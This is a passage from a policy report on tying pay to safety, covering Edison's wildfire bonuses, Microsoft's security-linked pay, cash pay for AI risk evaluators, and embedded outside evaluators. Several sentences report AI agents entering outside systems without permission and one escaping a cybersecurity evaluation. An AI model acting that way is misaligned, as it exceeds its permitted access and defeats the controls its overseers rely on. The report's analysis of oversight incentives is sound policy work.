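Edison replied that its executives had also lost money on their stock. The equity awards that Pizarro and three colleagues held just before the fire had lost nearly 40% of their value by February 2026. For anyone with many unvested awards, that was a much larger penalty than the bonus cut. But seven weeks after the fire, the directors increased Pizarro's long-term award as a percentage of his salary, partly to retain him. Edison sets these awards in dollars, so a lower share price also means more shares. An award of $2.4 million, roughly the value of Pizarro's 2025 restricted stock units,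 equals 30,000 shares at the pre-fire price of about $80 and 48,000 shares at $50, the price they fell to the next month.

### The dispute over accountability

Consumer advocates had criticised the pay rules before the Eaton bonuses. In 2024 Edison's equipment started 178 fires, up from 90 the year before, and five contractors died working on its system. Four of its top five executives nevertheless received larger cash bonuses than in 2023. Mark Toney, who runs The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, called the law's accountability measures "toothless". His group has repeatedly asked regulators to reject Edison's plans, arguing that the company's directors have too much discretion in setting the goals and in deciding whether executives have met them.

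The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters* reported a broader criticism from Joy Chen, who leads a group of Eaton fire survivors. She blames the fire on moral hazard, meaning companies take less care when others pay for their mistakes. Pizarro responded that the law "keeps us very accountable" and that utilities need protection from bankruptcy because bankruptcy could raise customers' bills. Edison also argues that its equity awards encourage safety because a major fire can badly damage its share price.

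Edison's argument about equity is sound but incomplete, because the certificate weakens the incentive it relies on. In mid-March 2026, Edison was worth about $28 billion, at $72.92 a share. If an executive owned $20 million of its stock, the fire in the earlier example would cost her about $3.2 million on average without a certificate and $0.7 million with one. To make up for that $2.5 million difference, a pay plan would have to cancel nearly all of a bonus as large as Pizarro's for 2025 before it was cut.

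That comparison leaves out the certificate's requirements other than changing pay. Utilities must also carry out an approved wildfire plan, and that requirement could easily prevent more fires than any bonus.

### Have the pay rules prevented fires?

The public argument relies mostly on raw counts of fires and miles of wire, which can't separate the effect of pay from other causes. By early 2026 Edison had installed more than 7,000 miles of insulated wire in high-risk areas, according to Edison International (2026), but it could have done much of this under its wildfire plan regardless of what its executives' bonuses rewarded. The number of fires also depends on each year's weather and on utilities shutting off power in dangerous winds.

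The law is hard to study because the state's large utilities became subject to its pay and safety conditions at the same time. A researcher could compare them with utilities in other western states, but those states have different fire risks and liability rules. A better test might compare two kinds of equipment at the same utility, only one of which the bonus plan covers, although regulators may also have watched that kind more closely.

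The trend in fires isn't clearly encouraging either. The chair of the state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board reviewed the three big utilities' figures and said it "didn't look like a whole lot of progress was being made", according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Attempts to strengthen the law

California passed SB 254 in 2025 to strengthen the wildfire fund but left the optional wording on bonuses in place. The pay clause in Section 8389, as of January 2026, is nearly the same as the one the Wildfire Safety Division (2020) quoted in its guidance. The regulator proposed new pay guidelines in May 2026, and Edison raised the safety weighting for its utility executives from 55% to 60% for that year.

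SB 492, a 2026 bill, would have barred executives from receiving bonuses if their utility's equipment sparked a fire that damaged or destroyed more than 500 buildings (Austin, 2026, *California lawmakers' last-minute deal on compensation for wildfire victims falls apart*). Directors could not have waived the ban. But establishing the cause of a fire takes time. Edison decided its 2025 bonuses about 13 months after the Eaton fire, and the county's report came six months later. Such a ban works only if the company withholds bonuses until investigators finish, or can recover them afterwards. It would also give executives another reason to dispute the cause.

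The Assembly let the bill die on 1 September. Utilities had opposed it mainly because it did little to reduce their liability, so its failure doesn't show that lawmakers rejected the penalty. Edison's share price rose by nearly 9% that day. An executive with $20 million of its stock would have gained about $1.8 million, more than Pizarro lost in bonus because of the Eaton fire. Equity pay rewards executives for winning legal protection as well as for preventing fires.

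By November the utilities wanted a permanent cap on what shareholders pay for fires, even when a utility was negligent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). Edison said a cap would not change its focus on safety.

### What an AI law could copy

An AI law could similarly offer developers a legal benefit if a regulator approves their executive pay plans. The regulator wouldn't have to set salaries, but it could require developers to publish their plans, as California's utilities must, so that outsiders could object to weak targets. It could also require a minimum deferral period and make the penalty for a fatal failure mandatory.

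The benefit a state offers for an approved plan would matter more than the plan's details. A state could let courts presume that a developer with an approved plan had taken reasonable care, but this would reduce shareholders' losses from a disaster, as California's certificate does. Requiring an approved plan for government contracts would avoid that problem, though it would have little effect on a developer that sells mostly to private customers.

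Other parts of the system depend on utilities being regulated monopolies. The CPUC can offer them protection because it controls the prices they charge and decides who pays for a fire. According to LegiPlex, existing law also makes shareholders, rather than customers, pay utility officers' compensation. A state that doesn't set an AI developer's prices can't easily enforce a similar rule. Utilities can ask to recover the cost of safety work from customers who have few alternatives, whereas an AI developer that raises its prices may lose customers to a competitor.

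Legislators writing a similar law for AI would also need to decide whose pay it covers. Section 8389 covers only executive officers, but engineers and safety staff at AI developers also influence release decisions. Extending the rules to everyone with equity would be cumbersome, so a regulator might limit them to people who can approve or block a release. Even then, staff could leave for a developer outside the state's jurisdiction.

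Neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the federal whistleblower bill described earlier sets conditions on executive pay. SB 53 covers safety disclosures and whistleblowers, and the federal bill covers retaliation. No bill from California's last session can still add such a condition, because all unfinished legislation lapsed on 30 November 2026, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Newsom had suggested a special session on wildfire liability and AI, but both subjects will probably fall to the new legislature, which returns on 4 January 2027, the day a new governor takes office.

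## Microsoft's decision to tie pay to security

No law required Microsoft to link pay to security, but it announced the change about a month after a US government board condemned its security culture. The change also applied to employees at much lower levels than California's utility rules do, because security became part of every employee's performance review.

### The breach and the government's report

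In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key, the secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in, and used it to forge logins.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside security experts, published its report on the breach in April 2024. It found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys that year, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The State Department discovered the intrusion with the help of detailed activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

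An outage annoys customers immediately, but an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. The breach also seems to have done little commercial damage. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose by 23% in the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2023, according to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, the proxy statement that reported executive pay for that year. Shareholders therefore had only a weak financial reason to demand better security.

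### Nadella's reduced bonus in 2024

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, has a salary of $2.5 million and a target cash bonus of $7.5 million. In fiscal 2024, 70% of the bonus depended on revenue and operating profit. The other 30% depended on the directors' assessment of his work in three categories, none of which was security. They scored him at 150%, 160% and 145% of target, and credited him with "reaffirming security as the top priority above all else".

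In the year of the government's report, the whole formula came to 142% of target, or about $10.7 million. Nadella then asked the directors to pay him less "to reflect his personal accountability", as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2024 Pay Reaches $79M, Up 63% YOY*. He received $5.2 million, about half the formula amount.

Nadella's total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million. Without the cut, it would have been $5.5 million higher, according to Newsio's *Microsoft CEO Nadella asked for pay reduction after security slip* (2024), so he gave up about 6.5% of what he would have received. As at Transocean and Edison, the formula paid out well after a serious failure and someone had to override it, but at Microsoft, Nadella himself asked for the cut to his pay.

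### What security is worth to executives

For fiscal 2025, Microsoft merged two of the old categories and added one for security, worth 10% of Nadella's target bonus. The directors gave him 140% out of a possible 200%, according to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The table combines the proxy statement's bonus figures with the breakdown of his total pay in *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on the German site finanzen.net.

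| Part of Nadella's fiscal 2025 pay | At target | As reported | Share of reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5m | $2.5m | 2.6% |
| Cash bonus for security | $0.75m | $1.05m | 1.1% |
| Rest of cash bonus | $6.75m | $8.5m | 8.8% |
| Stock awards | $50m | $84.2m | 87.3% |
| Other | – | $0.2m | 0.2% |
| Total | $60m | $96.5m | 100% |

(The reported value of the stock is well above target partly because Microsoft's share price had risen.)

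Nadella could have earned between nothing and $1.5 million, depending on his security score. A 3% change in the value of his $50 million target stock award would be worth the same amount. In 2024 he gave up $5.5 million, more than three times the most he could have lost under the new category.

Nadella's stock awards have no security measure. They pay out after three years, and in 2025 the number of shares depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business, with Azure and similar cloud services counting for 35%. Microsoft then adjusts the number according to how its total shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) ranks among S&P 500 companies. A rank in the bottom fifth cuts the award by 25%, while a rank in the top fifth raises it by 50% if the return is positive. This adjustment makes the award convex, because on an award of $50 million Nadella could gain $25 million but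 lose only $12.5 million.

Within the cash bonus, though, the security score is large enough to matter. The published results imply that operating profit made up 35% of Nadella's target bonus, and that each extra $1 billion of profit in 2025 added about $165,000 to his bonus. If Microsoft had spent another $1 billion on security that year, the directors could have offset his loss by raising his security score from 140% to 162%. Compensating him for delaying a major cloud product would have been much harder, because slower revenue growth could also have reduced his stock award.

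For the other top executives, half of the bonus depended on the directors' assessment. If security made up a third of that half, about $417,000 of the target bonus for Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, depended on it. This was 1.8% of her $23 million target pay, a slightly larger share than Nadella's 1.25%.

### How the directors judge security

Microsoft's compensation committee scores the company's executives, and the independent directors as a group also take part in scoring Nadella. The evidence they consider for his score includes his own evaluation of the year and the views of senior executives who work for him.

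The committee's criteria include how well executives reduce security risks, speed up the response to attacks and build a "security mindset culture". Microsoft justified the 140% score by citing work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers, progress in all six areas of its security programme, a new partnership with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of this is evidence of effort. The number of engineers is relevant because Nadella can move staff to security from other work. Helping hospitals is worthwhile but does little to prevent the theft of another signing key.

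Judgement has an advantage over a count of breaches because directors can give credit for retiring old keys before anyone steals one. But they may also score too generously. Nadella's three scores averaged 151.67% in 2025, the same as in 2024, when security was not a category.

Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that weak Xbox revenue reduced Nadella's cash bonus. That is hard to reconcile with the $10.3 million bonus in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, up from $9.6 million the year before. Xbox revenue was a measure for his stock awards in 2025, and the reported value of those awards did fall, to $77.5 million. If security kept its 10% weight in 2026, even a perfect score would have contributed only $1.5 million, or 1.7% of his total pay.

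Shareholders have shown little sign of wanting a stronger link between pay and security. More than 91% of votes cast at the 2024 annual meeting supported Microsoft's executive pay, compared with more than 93% the year before. Microsoft scheduled the vote on the 2026 package for 8 December (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*, 2026).

Microsoft can also claw back executives' pay after misconduct or a correction to its accounts. This goes further than the policy Anthropic described in its prospectus. An executive who concealed a breach might well lose pay under Microsoft's policy, but one who neglected old keys for years probably would not.

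### Security in every employee's review

In August 2024, Microsoft's head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, told staff in an internal memo published by The Verge that security would become a "core priority" for everyone. Employees would have to describe their security work in their regular reviews and discuss it with their managers. A poor record could affect their bonuses, raises and chances of promotion. Microsoft told shareholders that security was now "a dimension of rewards decisions across the Company".

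This could influence an engineer more than the new bonus category influences Nadella. Suppose she earns a salary of $200,000 and skips a security check to finish a feature on time. Her manager cuts her $30,000 bonus by a fifth, halves her 4% raise, and delays by a year a promotion worth $50,000 annually. She loses $60,000 in the first year, or 30% of her salary. She can also do the check herself, whereas Nadella can only set priorities and hope that thousands of people follow them.

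The weak point is her manager, who may praise her for finishing the feature and overlook the missing check if his own review depends on shipping it. Managers also have to judge very different jobs. An engineer who maintains login systems can do a great deal for security, while someone in marketing may do little beyond completing training and reporting suspicious emails. If managers reward whatever is easiest to list, they recreate the problem in the multitask model described earlier, in which employees neglect work that is hard to measure.

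A review criterion also competes with every other reward. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* reported that in November 2026 Microsoft's Azure division introduced larger stock awards for its strongest performers and tougher conversations for those who fell short. The division's head told staff that competition had "never been more intense". The bigger awards could help security if managers count preventing a breach as strong performance. But if they mostly count new products, an engineer who stops to fix an old one will risk missing a larger award.

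### Has security improved?

Microsoft has made changes that address the cause of the 2023 breach. In September 2024 it reported that its main login systems now replaced their signing keys automatically and kept them in specially protected hardware. These changes are real improvements but weak evidence that the pay policy worked, because the security programme began in November 2023, before Microsoft linked pay to it, and the government's report had put the company under heavy pressure to fix this fault.

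Microsoft has also had serious security failures since it tied pay to security. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, that an initial patch had not completely fixed. The attacks came just after the end of fiscal 2025, the first year with a security score. A flaw can easily date from the year an annual bonus covers but come to light too late to affect it.

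Neither the improvement nor the failures can show whether pay made a difference. Suppose a company suffers a major breach once every two years on average, and a new policy halves that rate. The chance of three years without a breach rises from 22% to 47%. Three years without a breach would therefore be weak evidence that the policy worked, and one breach in that time would be weak evidence that it failed.

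Data on more frequent events, such as how long engineers take to fix known flaws, would be more informative. But Microsoft introduced the review criterion for all staff at once, while also moving thousands of engineers to security work, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. If it had started with half of its product teams, it could have checked whether those teams fixed flaws faster than the others.

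### Pay after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems without permission. As of early December, none of the four companies had publicly announced a bonus cut, a new criterion for performance reviews or a safety-linked award in response.

It is too early to conclude much from this. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, normally report executive pay in the spring, so any cut to 2026 bonuses may not become public until 2027. OpenAI is private and could change its staff reviews without announcing it. Microsoft itself took about ten months after the breach to announce that it would tie executives' pay to security.

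The evidence on Anthropic is a little stronger. The company disclosed that its models had breached other organisations, and when it later published its executives' terms in October, the reported vesting conditions still included nothing about safety.

Microsoft also acted only after an official report described its failings in detail. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, which makes a similar report on an AI developer less likely. Without such a report, a company's own directors have to decide how serious an incident was and who was responsible, and they may prefer to call it a technical problem.

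A bonus cut like Nadella's would also have little financial effect on some AI executives. Altman has little pay to cut, and a $5.5 million cut would equal only about 0.03% of Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic. Such a cut might still show employees that their leaders take an incident seriously, though nobody has measured whether Nadella's did.

Changing engineers' reviews looks more promising. A developer could require the engineers who run cybersecurity evaluations, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, to test the barriers first, and could assess the quality of those tests in their reviews. Someone outside the team could check the barriers by trying to get out. An engineer who found a gap and postponed the evaluation could then cite the gap at her next review to justify the delay.

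## Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity

A good performance review gives an engineer some credit for postponing a launch, but it won't make up for a large fall in the value of her shares. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI developers pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Risk evaluators are the people who judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release.

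### What cash would change

Scholl pointed out that the people responsible for warning about risks receive much of their pay in equity, so giving a warning could cost them a lot of money.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples joins the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. If her findings delay a model and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $200,000 on her $2 million grant. If the company had promised her $500,000 in cash each year for four years instead, she would lose nothing. She would even have a small financial reason to oppose Release B, the one with a 2% chance of destroying the developer. Her shares would gain $156,000 from it on average, but if the company still owed her the full $2 million in cash, she would lose $40,000 on average. (She could probably find another job, so her real loss would be smaller.)

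Paying an evaluator in cash doesn't protect her from dismissal. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, an evaluator who fears being fired might keep quiet to protect her salary.

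### Is a costly warning more believable?

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, supported Scholl's proposal but gave the strongest objection he knew. An evaluator who owns equity loses money by giving a warning, so her colleagues have more reason to believe her. They may also be more loyal to someone who is paid the same way they are, and more willing to accept a decision that costs them money. Paying evaluators differently could make them look like part of a rival group.

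The table shows this trade-off with invented numbers for a company that tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Evaluators paid in equity warn only when they are very sure, while those paid in cash warn more freely.

| Evaluators' pay | Correct warnings | False warnings | Dangerous models approved | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| Cash | 9 | 18 | 1 | 33% |

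If the company holds back every model that evaluators warn about, paying evaluators in cash reduces the number of dangerous releases from four to one. But if its executives ignore any warning that is more likely to be wrong than right, they will ignore every warning from cash-paid evaluators and release all ten dangerous models. Greenblatt thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators who fail to warn and how much from companies that ignore warnings.

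One reply to the objection was that a process is already broken if executives need to see an evaluator make a personal sacrifice before they act on a warning. In a sound process, the evaluator would estimate the risk, and the company would do what it had already promised to do at that level of risk. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect AI developers to have such a process, and he noted that deciding the right responses in advance is hard. He still concluded that developers should pay evaluators in cash.

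His conclusion seems right, because a company has other ways to make warnings believable. For example, it could ask a second team to repeat the test, which would eliminate many of the 18 false warnings. It has no comparable way to recover a warning that an evaluator withheld.

### The cost, and who counts as an evaluator

A participant in the same discussion estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large developers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so replacing the equity of 50 evaluators at that rate would cost $75 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue.

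Recruits might ask for more cash than the shares are currently worth, though. If the engineer expects the share price to rise 30% a year, she expects her $2 million grant to bring her about $4 million as it vests over four years. She might therefore see $2 million in cash as a large pay cut, even though it is worth the same today.

Deciding whom to pay in cash is harder than finding the money. The evaluation team is an obvious choice, but the executives who receive its report and make the final decision have a larger conflict of interest. Paying the team in cash might make its report more honest, but a founder with $20 billion of stock would still have the same reasons to ignore it. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity and choose most of the directors, but they don't decide on releases.

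Some participants wanted a much wider rule. One would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold ordinary equity, so that more people could judge the risks without a financial interest in the answer. The same person suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when it had been reached, perhaps decades later.

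If the rule applied only to risk evaluators, an engineer who moved to the evaluation team for a year would have to give up new grants and sell her vested shares, and she might refuse the job for that reason. If she could keep her old shares, she would still have a conflict of interest. If the company's shares traded publicly, the company would also have to forbid her from buying them with her cash.

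### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

Scholl raised the issue again when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, since equity could bias an employee's judgement of a model's safety, or give someone who saw the danger clearly a selfish reason to go ahead. He accepted that refusing equity would largely remove this problem, although a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

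He still planned to accept his equity for now and to reconsider once he knew the job better. He considered what he could donate, his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. A plan to donate the money wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, and neither would the Anthropic founders' pledges.

Carlsmith also distinguished several policies. A developer could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while matching other teams' total pay. It could instead pay safety staff less, or change nothing and leave them under informal pressure to turn down their equity. He worried that lower pay would drive away researchers who care about both safety and money. A safety team would probably lose good candidates if joining it meant giving up $1.5 million a year in stock that they could earn by improving the same company's products. Scholl's proposal avoids this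 only if the cash roughly matches the value of the equity.

### Control staff in banks and the EU's code

Banking regulators faced a similar problem with control staff, such as compliance officers and internal auditors. The PRA's pay rules require British banks to reward these employees for how well they do their own jobs, independently of the results of the business they check. A compliance officer who blocks a trade therefore shouldn't lose her bonus because the trading desk earned less.

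The rules don't require banks to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. The usual minimum proportion of shares in bonuses also applies to any evaluator who is a material risk taker. Owning shares is less of a problem at a bank than it would be at an AI developer. If a bank's evaluator blocks a deal that would have added $10 million to the value of a $50 billion bank, she loses $20 on $100,000 of shares. An evaluator at an AI developer with $100,000 of shares would lose $10,000 if her decision to hold back a major model lowered the share price by 10%. Separating her bonus from the product team's results would not help much, because the value of her shares would still depend on the same product.

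The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for developers that sign the code to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that the people who assess and reduce severe risks have incentives, and enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. But this wording doesn't mention cash or equity, so a developer could add a small safety bonus and claim to comply while its evaluators still held millions of dollars in stock.

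### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how AI developers pay their evaluators. The best evidence on a similar problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client. Factories in the standard system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of the work, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

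Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
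- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

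Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution in the factories where they had the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

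Emissions also fell under the new system by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders. An accurate report on an AI model will likewise do less good if nobody is prepared to act on it.

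Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor paid a very low fee could not afford to take the readings. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but that evidence didn't come from the randomized comparison.

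The Gujarat audit trial doesn't show that replacing an evaluator's equity with cash would be enough. The auditors already received cash, and their reports were often false because the factories they audited chose them and could replace them. An evaluator employed by an AI developer is in a similar position, since the company can dismiss her or move her to other work.

Back-checks would also be harder to copy. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a particular network, but would find it much harder to check a prediction about how the model will behave once customers use it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that evaluators can learn much from test results about settings they didn't test.

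### Withdrawing payment for missed dangers

A fixed fee gives an evaluator no reason to be dishonest, but little reason to work hard. A participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved their warnings right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude anyone without other income. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) gives a different reason not to pay evaluators only for the dangers they find.

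Bova and colleagues model a market in which the government pays private evaluators to oversee AI companies. Each evaluator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. They compare two ways of paying evaluators. A "bounty" pays evaluators only when they catch unsafe conduct. "Vigilant incentives" pay them every time, but the government takes the money back if it finds they missed unsafe conduct.

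In the paper's main example, evaluators with good tools have a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and evaluators without them have no chance. The table shows the evaluator's average profit in this example if the tools cost $1 million and the payment is $1.2 million.

| What the companies do | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
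| Always act safely | −$1m | $0 | +$0.2m | +$1.2m |
| Act safely only if the evaluator has good tools | −$1m | $0 | +$0.2m | $0 |
| Always act unsafely | −$0.28m | $0 | −$0.57m | $0 |

The middle row matters most because it is the only one in which the evaluator's tools change what the companies do. Under a bounty, good tools deter the companies from taking risks, so the evaluator catches no one and earns nothing. She then stops investing in the tools, and the companies go back to taking risks. Under vigilant incentives, she earns $0.2 million if she deters them and nothing if she lets them get away with taking risks.

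The payment has to be large enough to cover the cost of the tools. It would have to be larger if a lazy evaluator had some chance of catching unsafe conduct, because she would sometimes keep the money anyway. With a 50% chance, for instance, the payment would have to exceed $1.33 million instead of $1 million. Bova and colleagues also warn that overly generous payments can lead to too much oversight when risks are low.

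This is a theoretical result, and it relies on the government discovering what the evaluator missed. If nobody checks, vigilant incentives become a fixed fee. The model also assumes that evaluators never accuse a safe company. A real evaluator who could lose her pay only by missing a danger might object to every release. Back-checks like Gujarat's could help with both problems by finding some missed dangers and some false alarms.

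### Who chooses and pays the embedded evaluators?

WYSO reported that Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators in the company, and that Altman promised to follow. Outside evaluators don't receive employee share grants, so embedding them could achieve much of what Scholl wanted without changing anyone's pay.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, as NPR pointed out, so Accenture could lose other business by publishing a damaging report. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic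 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic said that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture does not seem to meet the second condition. The first can also be difficult to meet. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that evaluators may have worked for an AI company and still own equity they can't yet sell. They may also hope for a job at a company they are evaluating.

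METR comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and relies mainly on foundations and other donors. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is roughly what OpenAI spent on stock pay for 47 average employees in 2025. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* explains that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. If it accepted shares that Anthropic's staff had pledged to charity, its budget could depend on Anthropic's share price.

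METR still relies on AI companies for free use of their models and for access to unreleased ones. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this worry influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stood by their findings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

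On 16 November OpenAI named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. How much OpenAI pays the last three, if anything, is unclear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before an evaluator can take a job at the company. Goodfire seems the least independent, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down.

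Assessors with no stake in OpenAI still need information from its employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who has been granted shares and has a worrying test result may be less willing to talk if her employer will know about the conversation.

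Both developers also choose their own evaluators, which Gujarat's factories could no longer do under the new system. Developers could instead pay into a central fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent body could use the money to hire and assign evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult because only a handful of organisations can do the work. Developers also fear leaks to competitors, and one measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

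## A safety-linked pay package worked through

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's staff to tell them about problems, and most staff will continue to hold equity. A developer could borrow pay terms from banks and other industries to give engineers and the chief executive more reason to speak up. The amounts in the packages below are invented, but several of the terms come from published proposals or existing rules.

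### What silence has to cost

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples now holds $3 million of equity and finds a flaw that nobody else has noticed. If she reports it, the company will delay the model and the share price will fall by 10%, which will cost her $300,000. Reporting the flaw would cost her nothing if she held the $3 million in cash instead.

The company could also hold back part of her pay and cancel it if it learns that she knew about the flaw and said nothing. If the chance of discovery is 40%, holding back $500,000 means silence costs her $200,000 on average, which is less than the $300,000 she saves by keeping quiet. The company would have to hold back more than $750,000 to make speaking up the better choice financially, because 40% of $750,000 is $300,000. In general, the amount held back must exceed the cost of speaking up divided by the chance of discovery.

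| Chance that the company learns of her silence | Pay that must be at stake if she holds $3m of shares | If she holds $1.5m of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 20% | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
| 40% | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| 80% | $375,000 | $187,500 |

Better detection therefore lets a company use a smaller penalty. For instance, if the company stores every test result automatically, an engineer will find it harder to claim that she never saw one.

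The table assumes that staying silent protects the value of her shares. If the price would fall by the same 10% when the flaw was discovered later, silence would save her only $180,000 on average, and having $450,000 at stake would be enough to offset that. But she could avoid the later fall by first selling her shares in a tender offer.

A company may be able to create this penalty without a new award by adding a malus clause to her existing shares, which would let it cancel the unvested ones if she conceals a flaw. If her $3 million vests evenly over four years and she sells none of it, the unvested part stays above $750,000 until the end of her third year. The clause would be a much weaker deterrent for a long-serving colleague with $20 million of vested shares and $1 million unvested. He would lose $2.1 million by raising the alarm but forfeit only $400,000 on average by staying silent.

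### A package for an engineer and one for a chief executive

Listed companies have recently gained more freedom to use long vesting periods. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on executive pay votes, used to expect most equity awards to depend on performance targets. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) explains that ISS now also looks favourably on awards that vest over at least five years, or over three years with a two-year restriction on selling most of the shares. Five-year vesting suits a safety condition better because it gives the company longer to cancel shares before they vest and would have to be clawed back.

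| Term | Engineer | Chief executive | Published basis | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1.5m over four years | $70m over five years | ISS policy on long vesting | Amounts |
| Cash paid during the job | $1m over four years | Salary only | Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash | Extending part of it to other engineers |
| Cash held back, with interest | $500,000 for six years | $30m for seven years | Deferral rules for British bankers | Amounts and periods |
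| Grounds for cancelling the held-back cash | Concealing a safety result | Concealment, or releasing a model before its required review | British rules on bankers who hide misconduct | The release condition |
| Who decides | Independent panel | Independent panel | None | The panel |

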